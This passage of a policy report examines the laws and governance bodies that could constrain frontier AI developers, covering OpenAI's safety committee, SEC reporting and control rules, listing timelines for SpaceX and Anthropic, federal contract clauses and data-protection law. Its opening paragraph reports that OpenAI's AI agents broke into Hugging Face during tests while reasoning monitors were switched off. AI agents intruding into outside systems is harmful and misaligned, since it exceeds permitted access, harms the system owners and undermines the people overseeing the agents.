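Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for information had delayed other models. But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time directors, has any staff of its own. It is also not known whether OpenAI told the committee about earlier warning signs before its AI agents broke into Hugging Face during tests in July 2026. The committee also depends on the company to notice problems, and OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible for the break-in. The systems that monitor its models' reasoning had not been running on those tests.

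It also has to oversee a business that most of the Foundation's directors help to run. Nine of the 11 also sit on OpenAI Group's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. The agreement required the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who sits only on its own board. The Foundation appointed one, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline and expects the appointment to strengthen the committee's work.

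If OpenAI breaks the agreement, California can sue it in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to certain major changes, such as a sale of control or the loss of its right to appoint directors, but the agreement gives the attorney general no explicit veto.

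The public sees much less. OpenAI Group must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and the first was due around the end of October 2026. The contract that sets out the safety committee's approval rights went to the attorney general but not to the public. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that critics thought the deal was full of holes when OpenAI announced it.

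None of the commitments mentions a usage log or limits what senior staff may do with unreleased models. The safety committee could probably demand a log, because its authority covers security practices during development as well as after release. Altman left the committee in September 2024, so he would have no vote on the matter. This makes the committee a more promising check on an insider's private use of a model than an audit committee that looks only at the accounts. But it would have to ask for the log and assign someone with enough time to review it.

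### Why Microsoft's audit does not cover OpenAI's controls

Microsoft is a public company with a large stake in OpenAI, but its auditor doesn't examine OpenAI's controls because Microsoft influences OpenAI but does not control it. An investor in that position uses the equity method, which means it records its share of the other company's profit or loss and does not add that company's sales, costs and assets to its own.

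SEC staff guidance on these investments, last revised in 2007, excludes controls over entries in the other company's books from the investor's own ICFR. The investor needs controls only over the figures in its own accounts, such as its share of the loss and the investment's carrying value. The auditors' standard, AS 2201, ordinarily limits an audit of the investor's controls to the same scope.

Suppose Microsoft owns 25% of OpenAI, and OpenAI reports a $20 billion loss. Microsoft records a $5 billion loss, and its auditor, Deloitte, tests whether Microsoft used the right accounts and the right percentage. If OpenAI's staff had hidden $4 billion of computing costs, Microsoft's share of the loss would be $1 billion too small, but Microsoft's own controls could still have worked as intended. If xAI's staff hid costs in the same way, SpaceX's controls could not have worked as intended, because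 SpaceX consolidates xAI's accounts.

Microsoft's stake still gives OpenAI a practical reason to keep having an audit, because Microsoft's auditor, Deloitte, can use OpenAI's audited accounts as evidence for Microsoft's figure. SEC rules can also require an investor to file the other company's accounts if the investment is large enough, usually when it reaches 20% on a test of the investor's assets or income. Microsoft is probably too profitable for its OpenAI stake to reach that threshold. The stake reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025, but Microsoft had earned almost $124 billion before tax in its previous fiscal year.

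### Should large private companies have to report?

In October 2021 Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, argued in a speech called *Going Dark* that companies worth billions could now grow for years without telling the public much about themselves. Ordinary people still bore some of the risk, she said, because pension and mutual funds put their savings into these companies. She wanted the SEC to reconsider how it counts holders of record. Renee Jones, a law professor who was running the SEC's corporation finance division at the time of Lee's speech, had argued in *The Unicorn Governance Trap* (2017) that plentiful private money had let founders of very large startups escape discipline from both venture investors and the stock market.

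The SEC has some power to redefine "held of record" without Congress. It put a revision on its agenda in 2022 but never proposed one. Counting the people behind pooled vehicles would require a company like the one in the example above to register. But a company that wanted to stay private could shut out vehicles with many small investors and sell only to large institutions. The public would then lose access to its shares and still not get the disclosures that registration requires.

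Senator Jack Reed's Private Markets Transparency and Accountability Act, first introduced in 2022, would avoid this by basing the duty to report on size. A company would have to report if it was worth at least $700 million, excluding insiders' shares, or if it had $5 billion in revenue and 5,000 employees. OpenAI would easily qualify. Donald Langevoort and Robert Thompson gave a rationale for this approach in a 2013 article on "publicness", arguing that much of the regulation of public companies is about the power large companies have over society, and only partly about protecting investors. A size test suits AI developers better than a count of shareholders, since people who own no shares could suffer most from a developer's mistakes.

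Defenders of private status answer that professional investors can look after themselves, and that reporting is expensive and makes managers focus on the next quarter. The SEC staff's 2012 report, as quoted by Widener Law, mentions evidence that private companies have "less myopic investment strategies" than public ones. In *Unicorniphobia*, the law professor Alexander Platt argues that critics have shown neither that large private companies are especially dangerous nor that SEC reporting would make them safer.

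The argument about cost is weak for a company that spent $34 billion in 2025. The argument about sophisticated investors is stronger but has clear limits. Professional investors put large sums into FTX, a private cryptocurrency exchange once valued at $32 billion. Its collapse in 2022 revealed that it had almost no working financial controls. Investors competing to buy into a popular company may not be able to demand much from it. Even OpenAI's backers want a clearer view of its finances before it goes public, according to Dina.

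The concern about short-term pressure is harder to dismiss for an AI developer. OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in, and a listed company might hesitate to do that if it expected its share price to fall. But private investors also want returns, and OpenAI was trying to raise money from them that autumn. A single pause at one company is weak evidence about whether private investors are more patient than public shareholders.

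Platt's doubts about what reporting would achieve matter most for misuse by insiders. Reed's bill would probably have made OpenAI publish its accounts and disclose its executives' business interests, and it might have subjected the company to the disputed SEC requirement to control access to assets. But it would not have revealed what an executive had asked an unreleased model to do.

Congress is more interested in making private investment easier. In December 2025 the House passed the INVEST Act, which would let certain venture funds take up to 500 investors instead of 250 without registering as investment companies. Each of those funds could still count as a single holder of record. OpenAI is very unlikely to face a new reporting duty before it lists.

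## What changes when a private developer lists, and when?

Most of a public company's control duties begin when its registration with the SEC takes effect, usually the day before its shares start trading. Two of the most demanding, management's report on the company's financial controls and the auditor's opinion on them, can wait until the second annual report after listing. That report should be due on 29 February 2028 for both SpaceX and Anthropic, and an SEC proposal could postpone the auditor's opinion until 2032. Listing doesn't require founders to give up control. Elon Musk can choose SpaceX's whole board, while Anthropic's founders share power with a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company.

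### What starts before or at listing

A few duties start before listing. Parts of Sarbanes-Oxley, including the ban on personal loans to directors and executives, apply once a company files a registration statement. OpenAI's confidential draft doesn't count as a filing for this purpose.

Investors can also sue the company if its prospectus contains a material untruth, without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The directors are liable too unless they show that they took proper care. This legal risk makes a prospectus a much better source than leaked accounts like OpenAI's. Two days after Anthropic filed its prospectus, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, could trace a loss of about $80 billion to notes that had risen in value along with the company's stock. He put its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at a positive $3.9 billion.

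Once its registration takes effect, a company must have internal accounting controls and disclosure controls, and it must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of finding it material. If an engineer had copied Anthropic's model weights in the spring of 2026, the company would not have had to file such a report, but today it would if it found the theft material.

Employees also gain some protection. Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley forbids a public company from punishing staff for reporting what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud, certain other kinds of fraud, or a breach of SEC rules. That would protect an engineer who reported false computing costs. It might not protect one who reported a chief executive's smear campaign, because the smear might not break any of the laws that section 806 lists.

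The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify every periodic report, starting with the first. Until management's first report on financial controls, they may leave out the statements about having set up those controls. They must still make the other statements, including their conclusion on whether the company's disclosure controls are effective. This limits the relief, since officers who know that their bookkeeping is unreliable can hardly call their disclosure controls effective. SpaceX's first two quarterly reports were due on 14 August and 16 November, so these duties already apply to Musk and his finance chief, Bret Johnsen.

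### What can wait for the second annual report

Since December 2006 the SEC has let a newly public company omit both management's report on ICFR and the auditor's attestation from its first annual report, as long as the company discloses the omission. The SEC wanted to let companies finish going public before they took on section 404.

Anthropic ticked the box for "non-accelerated filer" on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Companies in that category don't need an attestation. Every new company starts there, because the categories for larger companies are open only to those that have reported for at least 12 months and filed an annual report. Anthropic's third quarter ended on 30 September, so its financial year ends on 31 December. By the end of 2027 it will have met both conditions and will become a large accelerated filer, which needs an attestation. It did not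 tick the box for an emerging growth company, because its revenue, $16.8 billion in a single quarter, is far above the limit.

The table gives the resulting dates. OpenAI's column assumes that it lists in April 2027, which is only an example.

| Duty | SpaceX | Anthropic | OpenAI, if it lists in April 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal accounting controls, disclosure controls and incident reports | June 2026 | November 2026 | April 2027 |
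| First periodic report that officers certify | Second quarter of 2026, due 14 August 2026 | Probably the annual report for 2026, due 31 March 2027 | First quarter of 2027, due in May or June 2027 |
| First yearly description of cybersecurity | Due 31 March 2027 | Due 31 March 2027 | Due 30 March 2028 |
| Audit committee with a majority of independent members | September 2026 | February 2027 | July 2027 |
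| Audit committee with only independent members | June 2027 | November 2027 | April 2028 |
| Management's first ICFR report and the auditor's first attestation | Due 29 February 2028 | Due 29 February 2028 | Due 1 March 2029 |
| First attestation if the SEC adopts its proposal | Early 2032 | Early 2032 | Early 2033 |

SpaceX and Anthropic have the same deadline for their first report on internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), although SpaceX listed five months earlier. Under the SEC's rule, the deadline depends on the number of annual reports a company has filed, regardless of how long it has been public. SpaceX has more than 20 months between listing and its first ICFR report, and Anthropic has about 15. A company that lists in April has nearly two years.

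A control can therefore fail and be fixed before management has to assess it. Suppose a newly listed developer's finance staff wrongly book a $3 billion training run as equipment in December 2026. The auditor still has to audit the 2026 accounts and may well catch the error. But management doesn't have to assess the failed control until it prepares the 2027 report, where it can describe the control as effective if the company has fixed it by the end of that year. Investors might still learn of the weakness, since a company that knows of a material one will usually disclose it to avoid misleading them.

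Groupon, an online coupon company, listed in November 2011. In March 2012 it cut the revenue it had announced for its first quarter as a public company by $14.3 million and disclosed a material weakness in how it closed its books. Its first report on internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) was not due for another year. Material weaknesses are common in newly listed companies, often because the business has grown faster than its accounting department.

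A newly listed company can also phase in its audit committee. The committee needs one independent member at listing, an independent majority within 90 days, and only independent members after a year. Nasdaq gives the company the same year to reach the minimum of three members. SpaceX planned to start with two members, both independent, and add a third within the year.

### The SEC's five-year wait

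The SEC's May 2026 proposal would lengthen the wait for an attestation from about one year to at least five. *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations* (Perry, Walsh and Zepralka, 2026) explains the agency's reasoning. The SEC expects the five-year condition to affect few companies, because dropping it would raise the share that need an attestation only from 19.2% to 20.7%.

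The difference is small in number of companies, but those companies would include SpaceX and Anthropic, which together were worth more than $3 trillion when they listed. The SEC also argues that the existing five-year relief for emerging growth companies has generally not harmed investors. Those companies had annual revenue below about a billion dollars, so their record is weak evidence about what would happen at a company with many times that revenue.

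The proposal would also relax other duties for new companies. They could omit risk factors from their annual reports, skip the advisory vote on executive pay, and publish pay details for three executives instead of the current five. They would no longer have to describe how they review deals with their own insiders. Georgiev also objects to the loss of risk factors. For an AI developer, that loss could matter more than losing the attestation, because the risk factors are where it would normally warn investors that its staff or its models might do serious harm.

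The SEC concedes that attestations improve companies' accounts and management's own assessments. It asked whether investors might favor companies that voluntarily pay for an attestation. The audit firms have more than $400 million in fees at stake, according to Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*.

The comment period for the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) closed on 20 July. The agency has more than a year to adopt the proposal before SpaceX and Anthropic owe their first attestations, so the two companies may not have to meet the February 2028 deadline for the auditor's opinion. Under the proposal, management's report would still be due in early 2028, a month later than under the current rules.

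### What SpaceX told investors about its controls

SpaceX told investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its financial controls did not yet meet all of section 404's standards. It had not comprehensively documented them and had not tested them as the section requires. It had already found deficiencies and could not rule out a material weakness.

Lawyers write such warnings partly to protect the company from lawsuits, and many newly listed companies include similar ones. But SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public without having tested its financial controls to the standard required of public companies, which it had never had to do as a private company.

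xAI was in a less advanced state. SpaceX described it as an early-stage company at the time of the merger and said that it was still putting in place "controls and procedures appropriate for a larger organization like ours". Many of the steps to bring xAI into the group were not complete. That was four months after the merger, and SpaceX has had six more since. But the warning suggests that xAI had been training frontier models with the controls of a startup.

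SpaceX planned only two board committees, one for audit and one for compensation and nominations. Neither is specifically for AI safety or security, though the board can add committees later. The full board oversees the most significant risks, and management is responsible for the controls that reduce them. The audit committee helps oversee the company's legal compliance in general, so it would be a natural place to review xAI's compliance with AI statutes.

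In its warnings about its AI business, SpaceX mentions "internal versus external compute usage", a concern about how to divide computing capacity between the company's own projects and its customers. This has little to do with which employees may run an unreleased model or what they may use it for.

### What controlled-company status waives

Nasdaq exempts a controlled company from its rules that a majority of directors be independent and that only independent directors sit on the committees that set executives' pay and choose board candidates. The Standard's *SpaceX IPO filing shows Elon Musk can retain board control* reports that a controlled company still needs an independent audit committee. Its independent directors must also meet regularly without management, and the audit committee or another independent group of directors must review deals between the company and its insiders. Because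 the exemptions come from the exchange, they don't affect SEC rules or Sarbanes-Oxley.

SpaceX uses only part of this freedom. Its board was to have eight members at listing, and the board judged a majority of them, five, independent under Nasdaq's tests. SpaceX does use the exemption for pay and nominations, which are overseen by two independent directors and Antonio Gracias, who is not one of the five.

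Nasdaq's tests mostly concern a director's financial and family ties to the company, so they don't exclude people with long connections to Musk. Steve Jurvetson, one of the audit committee's two members, has been on SpaceX's board since 2009 and spent 11 years on the board of Tesla, Musk's car company. Ira Ehrenpreis, who chairs the committee on pay and nominations, is a current Tesla director. The five independent directors also include Donald Harrison, a senior executive at Google, which competes with xAI.

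Musk's votes matter more than any of these exemptions. Class B shares carry ten votes each, and their holders elect 51% of the board, rounded up, or five of the eight directors. Musk owns most of the Class B shares and has enough votes overall to choose the other three directors. Only Class B holders can remove him as chairman or chief executive.

The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected to this before the listing. It wants companies with unequal voting rights to move to one vote per share within seven years unless each class of shareholders votes to keep the unequal rights (CII 2026), but SpaceX's Class B rights have no end date.

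SpaceX's shareholders will also find it hard to sue its directors. The company is incorporated in Texas, and its bylaws let shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf only if they own at least 3% of the shares, worth about $52 billion at the $1.75 trillion valuation SpaceX sought. Shareholders who meet that threshold must then show fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of the law. Under that test, a board that never asked how executives used unreleased models would be unlikely to be held liable.

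The bylaws set similar requirements for shareholder proposals. A pension fund that wanted a vote on whether SpaceX should keep a usage log would need to hold 3% of the voting shares, alone or with others, for six months and then solicit the holders of 67% of the votes. SpaceX expects someone to eventually challenge the Texas law behind these requirements.

### Anthropic's trust and founders' share

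Anthropic told investors that it is also a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, but it splits control between two bodies. Musk's shares can outvote the rest on everything at SpaceX, but no single Class T share or block can do so at Anthropic, because each special class of stock has its own limited role.

| Class of stock | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
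| F | A company that the seven founders own | General matters and the other directors, with 50.1% of the vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |
| A | Public investors and others | General matters and the other directors, with one vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help balance profit against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The trustees are supposed to be independent, have no financial interest in the company, and have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trust's Class T stock carries no right to dividends or other money, so the trust gains nothing when the share price rises.

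The founders' single Class F share carries no economic rights either, but it holds 50.1% of the votes in any general vote, enough to decide the result. If investors proposed that Anthropic log how its staff use unreleased models and publish a summary each year, the founders could defeat the proposal even if every other voting share were cast for it.

As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the founders will largely run Anthropic, and together with the employees they can overrule the trust. The trust takes over once enough founders have left. Unlike Musk's Class B rights, the founders' power therefore has a possible end, though nobody can predict when it will come.

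Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. That description fits the newest member Anthropic has announced, Ben Bernanke, an economist who led the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from 2006 to 2014. This may be an advantage for internal controls, because the Federal Reserve supervises banks and its examiners routinely check whether a bank's own controls work.

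### Who could limit a chief executive's use of models

Any limits on what a chief executive does with an unreleased model would probably have to come from the board. At SpaceX, Musk has the votes to replace every director, so directors who imposed limits on him could lose their seats at the next annual election.

The rules on insider deals are a better check when an insider misuses a model to benefit another of his companies. Musk also runs Tesla and has interests in several other companies, and SpaceX's charter leaves him free to compete with SpaceX. If he let Tesla use $5 million worth of computing on an unreleased xAI model, SpaceX would normally have to disclose the arrangement, because it is far above the $120,000 threshold, and independent directors would have to review it. The directors would need some record of the use to value it. If he used the model for his own political campaign,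 there would be no second company and perhaps no transaction to review, although the cost of the computing might count as a perk.

Anthropic's board is in a stronger position. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs the board. But the trust chooses most of the directors, and the founders' 50.1% does not extend to those seats. As a majority, the trust's directors could require a usage log and have someone outside management read it, and Dario Amodei could not dismiss them for this. To get around them, he would need the support of other founders and of employees, any of whom could refuse or make his attempt public.

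## Which general laws require controls whether or not a developer is listed?

Several federal laws apply equally to OpenAI and its five listed rivals. Most of them punish people who lie, destroy evidence or retaliate against informants, but don't require particular controls. Federal contracts can require a control system, but the clause that does so probably doesn't cover the Defense Department's best-known agreements with AI developers. Separate defense rules require logs that trace activity to individual users, but only on systems that hold protected government information.

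### The parts of Sarbanes-Oxley that bind everyone

Some of the Act's crimes cover any person, whether or not a public company is involved. Section 1519 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy*, sets a maximum of 20 years in prison for knowingly destroying, hiding or falsifying a record to obstruct a federal investigation. The investigation need not have begun. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *19.4 Obstruction of Justice*, intending to obstruct a "contemplated" investigation is enough.

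Under section 1519, a chief executive who had staff delete entries from a usage log because the FBI might ask for them could go to prison, and so could any of those staff who knew the purpose. But the section doesn't require anyone to create a log or forbid routine deletion. A company that erases its logs every 30 days to save space, with no investigation in mind, doesn't violate it.

Courts can order a company to keep records it already has. In May 2025 a judge handling the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. That duty lasted until September and covered customers' use of the model, not staff's.

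An executive at a private company can be convicted of obstruction. Uber was still private in 2016, when hackers stole data on 57 million people. At the time, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating an earlier breach at the company. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC, under a related law, and of concealing a felony.

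The Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX)* describes another provision of the act, a criminal penalty for retaliation against informants that is now section 1513(e) of title 18. Anyone who deliberately harms a person, for instance by firing them, for giving a federal law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offense faces up to 10 years in prison. This would protect an OpenAI engineer who told the FBI that a colleague had stolen model weights, but not one who told only a director or a reporter.

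Section 806, the Act's civil protection for whistleblowers, covers some private companies because it also binds any "contractor, subcontractor, or agent" of a public company, according to the text in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the section also protects the employees of a public company's contractors. The case involved two people who had worked for private companies that managed Fidelity's mutual funds. The funds filed reports with the SEC but had no employees of their own, so section 806 would have protected nobody there if it covered only a public company's own staff.

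The dissenters warned that a public company's employee might now face a lawsuit from a babysitter. The majority did not decide how far the protection extends, and lower courts have since limited it. Later in 2014, a federal court in Pennsylvania rejected a claim by an employee who had reported that his private employer was overbilling the drugmaker Merck, a public company, because Merck was the alleged victim of the fraud and had not committed it.

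OpenAI supplies models to Microsoft, so it is a contractor of a public company. An engineer who reported that OpenAI was helping Microsoft mislead its shareholders would have a good claim under *Lawson*. An engineer who reported fraud against OpenAI's own investors would have a weaker claim, and an engineer who reported a chief executive's campaign against a regulator would probably have none. California's labor code offers broader protection because it covers employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of any law.

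### Fraud in private share sales

A private company's shares are still securities, so the SEC's main anti-fraud rule applies when OpenAI sells shares to a fund. In March 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company that had raised more than $700 million. Theranos had told investors it would take in over $100 million in 2014, but its revenue that year was little more than $100,000. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, gave up voting control and paid a $500,000 penalty to settle. A jury later convicted her of defrauding investors, and she went to prison.

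Investors had put that money into Theranos before anyone exposed the fraud. The law punished false statements but did not require Theranos to keep controls that might have caught them. A private developer that showed investors profits inflated by a falsely recorded training run could face the same charges if someone found the error and could prove that the company had acted knowingly or recklessly.

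The SEC also bars anyone, including a private company, from impeding a person who wants to report a possible securities violation to SEC staff. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because the company's severance agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower awards. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate similar terms at OpenAI. The rule helps people report what they know, but they can hardly report a use of a model that only the chief executive knows about.

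### The ethics clause in federal contracts

Federal agencies buy most goods and services under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). A contractor must follow the clauses in its contracts regardless of who owns its shares. The clause on internal control is FAR *52.203-13 Contractor Code of Business Ethics and Conduct*. Under FAR *3.1004 Contract clauses*, agencies include it in contracts that they expect to exceed $7.5 million and last at least 120 days. The threshold was $6 million until 1 October 2025, when an inflation adjustment published in the Federal Register (2025) took effect.

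Every contractor with this clause must adopt a written code of ethics within 30 days and "exercise due diligence to prevent and detect criminal conduct". It must also tell the agency's inspector general, in writing, if it has credible evidence of contract-related violations of federal criminal laws on fraud, bribery, illegal gifts or conflicts of interest, or of the civil False Claims Act, which penalizes false bills to the government.

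Larger contractors have 90 days to set up a training program and an internal control system, unless the contract is for a commercial product or service. They must:

- put someone sufficiently senior in charge and provide enough resources
- monitor and audit the business to detect crime, and periodically assess the risk of it
- give employees an anonymous or confidential way to report misconduct
- discipline people who commit misconduct or fail to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

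This clause covers more of internal control than section 404 does, because it isn't limited to the accounts. But unlike section 404, it requires neither an outside auditor's opinion nor a public report.

The Trump administration's rewrite of the FAR has barely changed the clause. *Procurement Memorandum 2026-06* (Bradley, 2025), which gives guidance to the Commerce Department's buyers, describes the relevant part of the FAR as "retained with minimal deletions". The only clause removed from that part concerned whistleblowers under the 2009 economic stimulus. Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process* reports that a formal rule proposed in June 2026 would also keep the requirement for a code of ethics.

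The clause mainly protects the government as a customer. Suppose a developer has a $50 million contract to build a custom model for the Department of Energy. If a manager uses an unreleased model to forge test results that the contract requires, the company must disclose the fraud. It would not have to disclose that the manager used the same model to break into a rival's network, because that crime is unrelated to the contract and hacking isn't on the list of offenses. The general duty of due diligence is not expressly limited to the contract, so a cautious company might monitor for other crimes too, though the clause doesn't specify how.

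An agency can bar a company from new federal contracts if one of its senior managers knowingly fails to disclose such an offense. This rule applies even if the contract doesn't contain the clause, until three years after the final payment.

Federal contractors' employees have separate protection against retaliation, which a rule in the Federal Register (2023) added to the FAR. It covers reports of waste and lawbreaking on a contract, and of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An engineer at a federal contractor who believed that an executive was using a model to design a weapon might therefore have better protection under the FAR than under section 806.

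### Which developers have such contracts

On 14 July 2025 the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All four were "other transaction agreements" for prototypes, which fall outside the standard procurement rules, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts*. Congress allows these agreements partly to attract technology companies that avoid ordinary government contracts.

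The ethics clause doesn't apply to such an agreement unless the two sides include it. It doesn't appear in the public notices of OpenAI's and Google's awards, as reproduced by HigherGov and EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025). According to those notices, the department committed only about $2 million to each company at first and expected the work to finish in July 2026. If a prototype succeeds, the department can order production under another agreement of the same kind, so a developer could supply it for years without signing a FAR contract.

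OpenAI and xAI have since made further deals with the Pentagon, and xAI's deal is for use on classified systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. It is unclear whether these deals include the clause. Anthropic disagreed with the Pentagon over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

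Developers also sell ordinary subscriptions to the government. In July 2025 xAI joined the General Services Administration's schedule, a list of approved suppliers (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*). Most of what agencies buy through the schedule is commercial, so it requires no control system. The prices may also be too low for the clause to apply. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies a year's access to their chatbots for $1.

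SpaceX is probably the developer most likely to need the full control system, because it builds spacecraft for NASA under contracts worth billions of dollars. Microsoft and Google have large defense contracts for cloud computing, but cloud computing is usually a commercial service. Even at SpaceX, a system designed to catch false test reports on a spacecraft wouldn't necessarily cover xAI's researchers.

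### What prosecutors look for

The clause's controls resemble those in the US Sentencing Guidelines, which judges consult when sentencing any organization for a federal crime. The FAR Councils, which write the procurement rules, proposed in 2007 to match the two more closely. Under the guidelines, a company with an effective compliance program can receive a lower fine, but normally not if a senior executive took part in the crime. The exception requires, among other conditions, that the program caught the offense before outsiders did and that the head of compliance reports directly to the board.

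Justice Department guidance revised in September 2024 comes much closer to addressing the misuse of AI. It tells prosecutors evaluating a company's compliance program to ask how the company guards against deliberate or reckless misuse of technology, "including by company insiders". Keeping a usage log would be a good answer. But prosecutors ask only once they are investigating a company, and lacking an answer does not itself break the law.

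### Defense rules on information security

Defense contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified military information have stricter duties under a Defense Department clause, DFARS 252.204-7012. They must report cyber incidents to the department within 72 hours of discovering them. They must also meet security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which number 110 in the version the department uses. Two of these are directly relevant to usage logs. A contractor must keep records good enough to investigate unlawful or unauthorized activity on its systems, and it must be able to trace each action to the user who took it.

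For years contractors mostly vouched for their own compliance. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the department began adding to contracts in November 2025, requires more checking. Depending on how sensitive the information is, contractors assess themselves or are assessed by an outside or government assessor, usually every three years. The published schedule called for much wider use of outside assessors from 10 November 2026. Contracts solely for off-the-shelf products are exempt.

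The NIST requirements apply to the systems that hold the protected information and the systems that secure them. A developer can therefore comply by keeping military data on a separate network that excludes its research computers. Even on the protected network, the company has considerable freedom to decide which events to record, so the log might show that a named employee used a model for two hours one evening but not what the employee asked it.

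These rules may spread beyond defense. According to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, the FAR rewrite includes a 2025 proposal on how all contractors handle such material, which the government calls "controlled unclassified information". The proposal would apply the same NIST requirements to many contracts with civilian agencies. Contractors cleared for classified work must also run insider-threat programs.

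### Personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any company that offers services to people in the EU and handles their personal data. The company must protect the data in proportion to the risk and make sure its staff use it only on the company's instructions. For a chatbot developer, that data includes customers' conversations. If an executive used an unreleased model to search those conversations for damaging material about a European official, the company would very likely break the GDPR.

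A developer would probably log who opens customers' data to show that it controls access. That log would miss an executive who used the model to compile a file on an official from public information alone. The GDPR might still apply, because compiling a file on a person is a use of personal data. But the records it requires cover the types of data use at a company, not each session with a model.

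In the United States, FTC orders can impose detailed controls on a single company, usually for 20 years. A May 2022 order required Twitter to limit employees' access to users' data and submit to outside assessments. The order remained in force after Elon Musk bought the company that October and took it private.

In late 2022 Musk told Twitter staff to give an outside writer full access to the company's systems. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, told Congress in 2024 that longtime security employees had stepped in to protect users' data because they were concerned about violating the FTC's order. A legal duty gave those employees grounds to resist the owner of a private company, which a voluntary policy might not have done. Twitter, now X, has since become part of xAI and then SpaceX, and the order also binds its successors. But the order protects users' data and doesn't limit what an executive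 may do with a model.

### The federal incident rule that is still pending

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, will require companies to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whether or not they are listed. The reporting requirement isn't in force yet, and until it is, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for a final rule and sent one to the White House on 1 October 2026, where it was still under review on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

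A company covered by the rule would have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The reports would go to the government, not the public. CISA's 2024 proposal covered any company that operated in a critical infrastructure sector and was too large to count as a small business. Information technology is one of those sectors, so the proposal would almost certainly have covered all six frontier developers.

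The final version may be narrower, as many commenters asked. CISA also held public meetings about it in June 2026. In *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) interpret the meetings as a sign of how the agency might settle the main disputes. If AI developers remain covered, OpenAI will have to report incidents whether or not it is listed, with a shorter deadline than the SEC's. The 2024 proposal would also require a company that reported an incident to keep the relevant logs for two years, but only if it already had them.

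### What these laws would do in the three test cases

| Law or rule | Copied weights | The unlogged insider | Would it produce a usage log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1519 | Punishes anyone who destroys evidence of the theft to obstruct investigators | Punishes deletion of a log for that purpose | No |
| FAR ethics clause | Usually irrelevant, unless the theft is connected with a contract | Irrelevant unless the misuse is connected with a contract | Perhaps for work on the contract |
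| DFARS and CMMC | Require access controls if the weights are on a protected system | Require traceable activity on that system | Partly, without necessarily recording what users ask |
| GDPR and FTC orders | Irrelevant unless the theft exposes personal data | Limit the use of customers' data | Only for access to personal data |
| CIRCIA, if the final rule covers developers | Would probably require a report | Probably irrelevant | No |

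If the government reimbursed a developer's costs, the developer could record false computing costs and submit inflated bills. The 2025 awards to OpenAI and Google were for fixed amounts, so recording costs falsely wouldn't directly change what the government owed. It could still be securities fraud if investors relied on the figures.

Trade-secret law gives every developer a reason to have controls against the copying of its weights. A company can sue a thief only if it took "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, so a developer that let any employee copy its weights might lose its case. But such measures can fail even at a company subject to every public-company duty. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied AI trade secrets into a notes application on his work laptop, converted them to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. He began in 2022, and Google did not discover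 the uploads until late 2023. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

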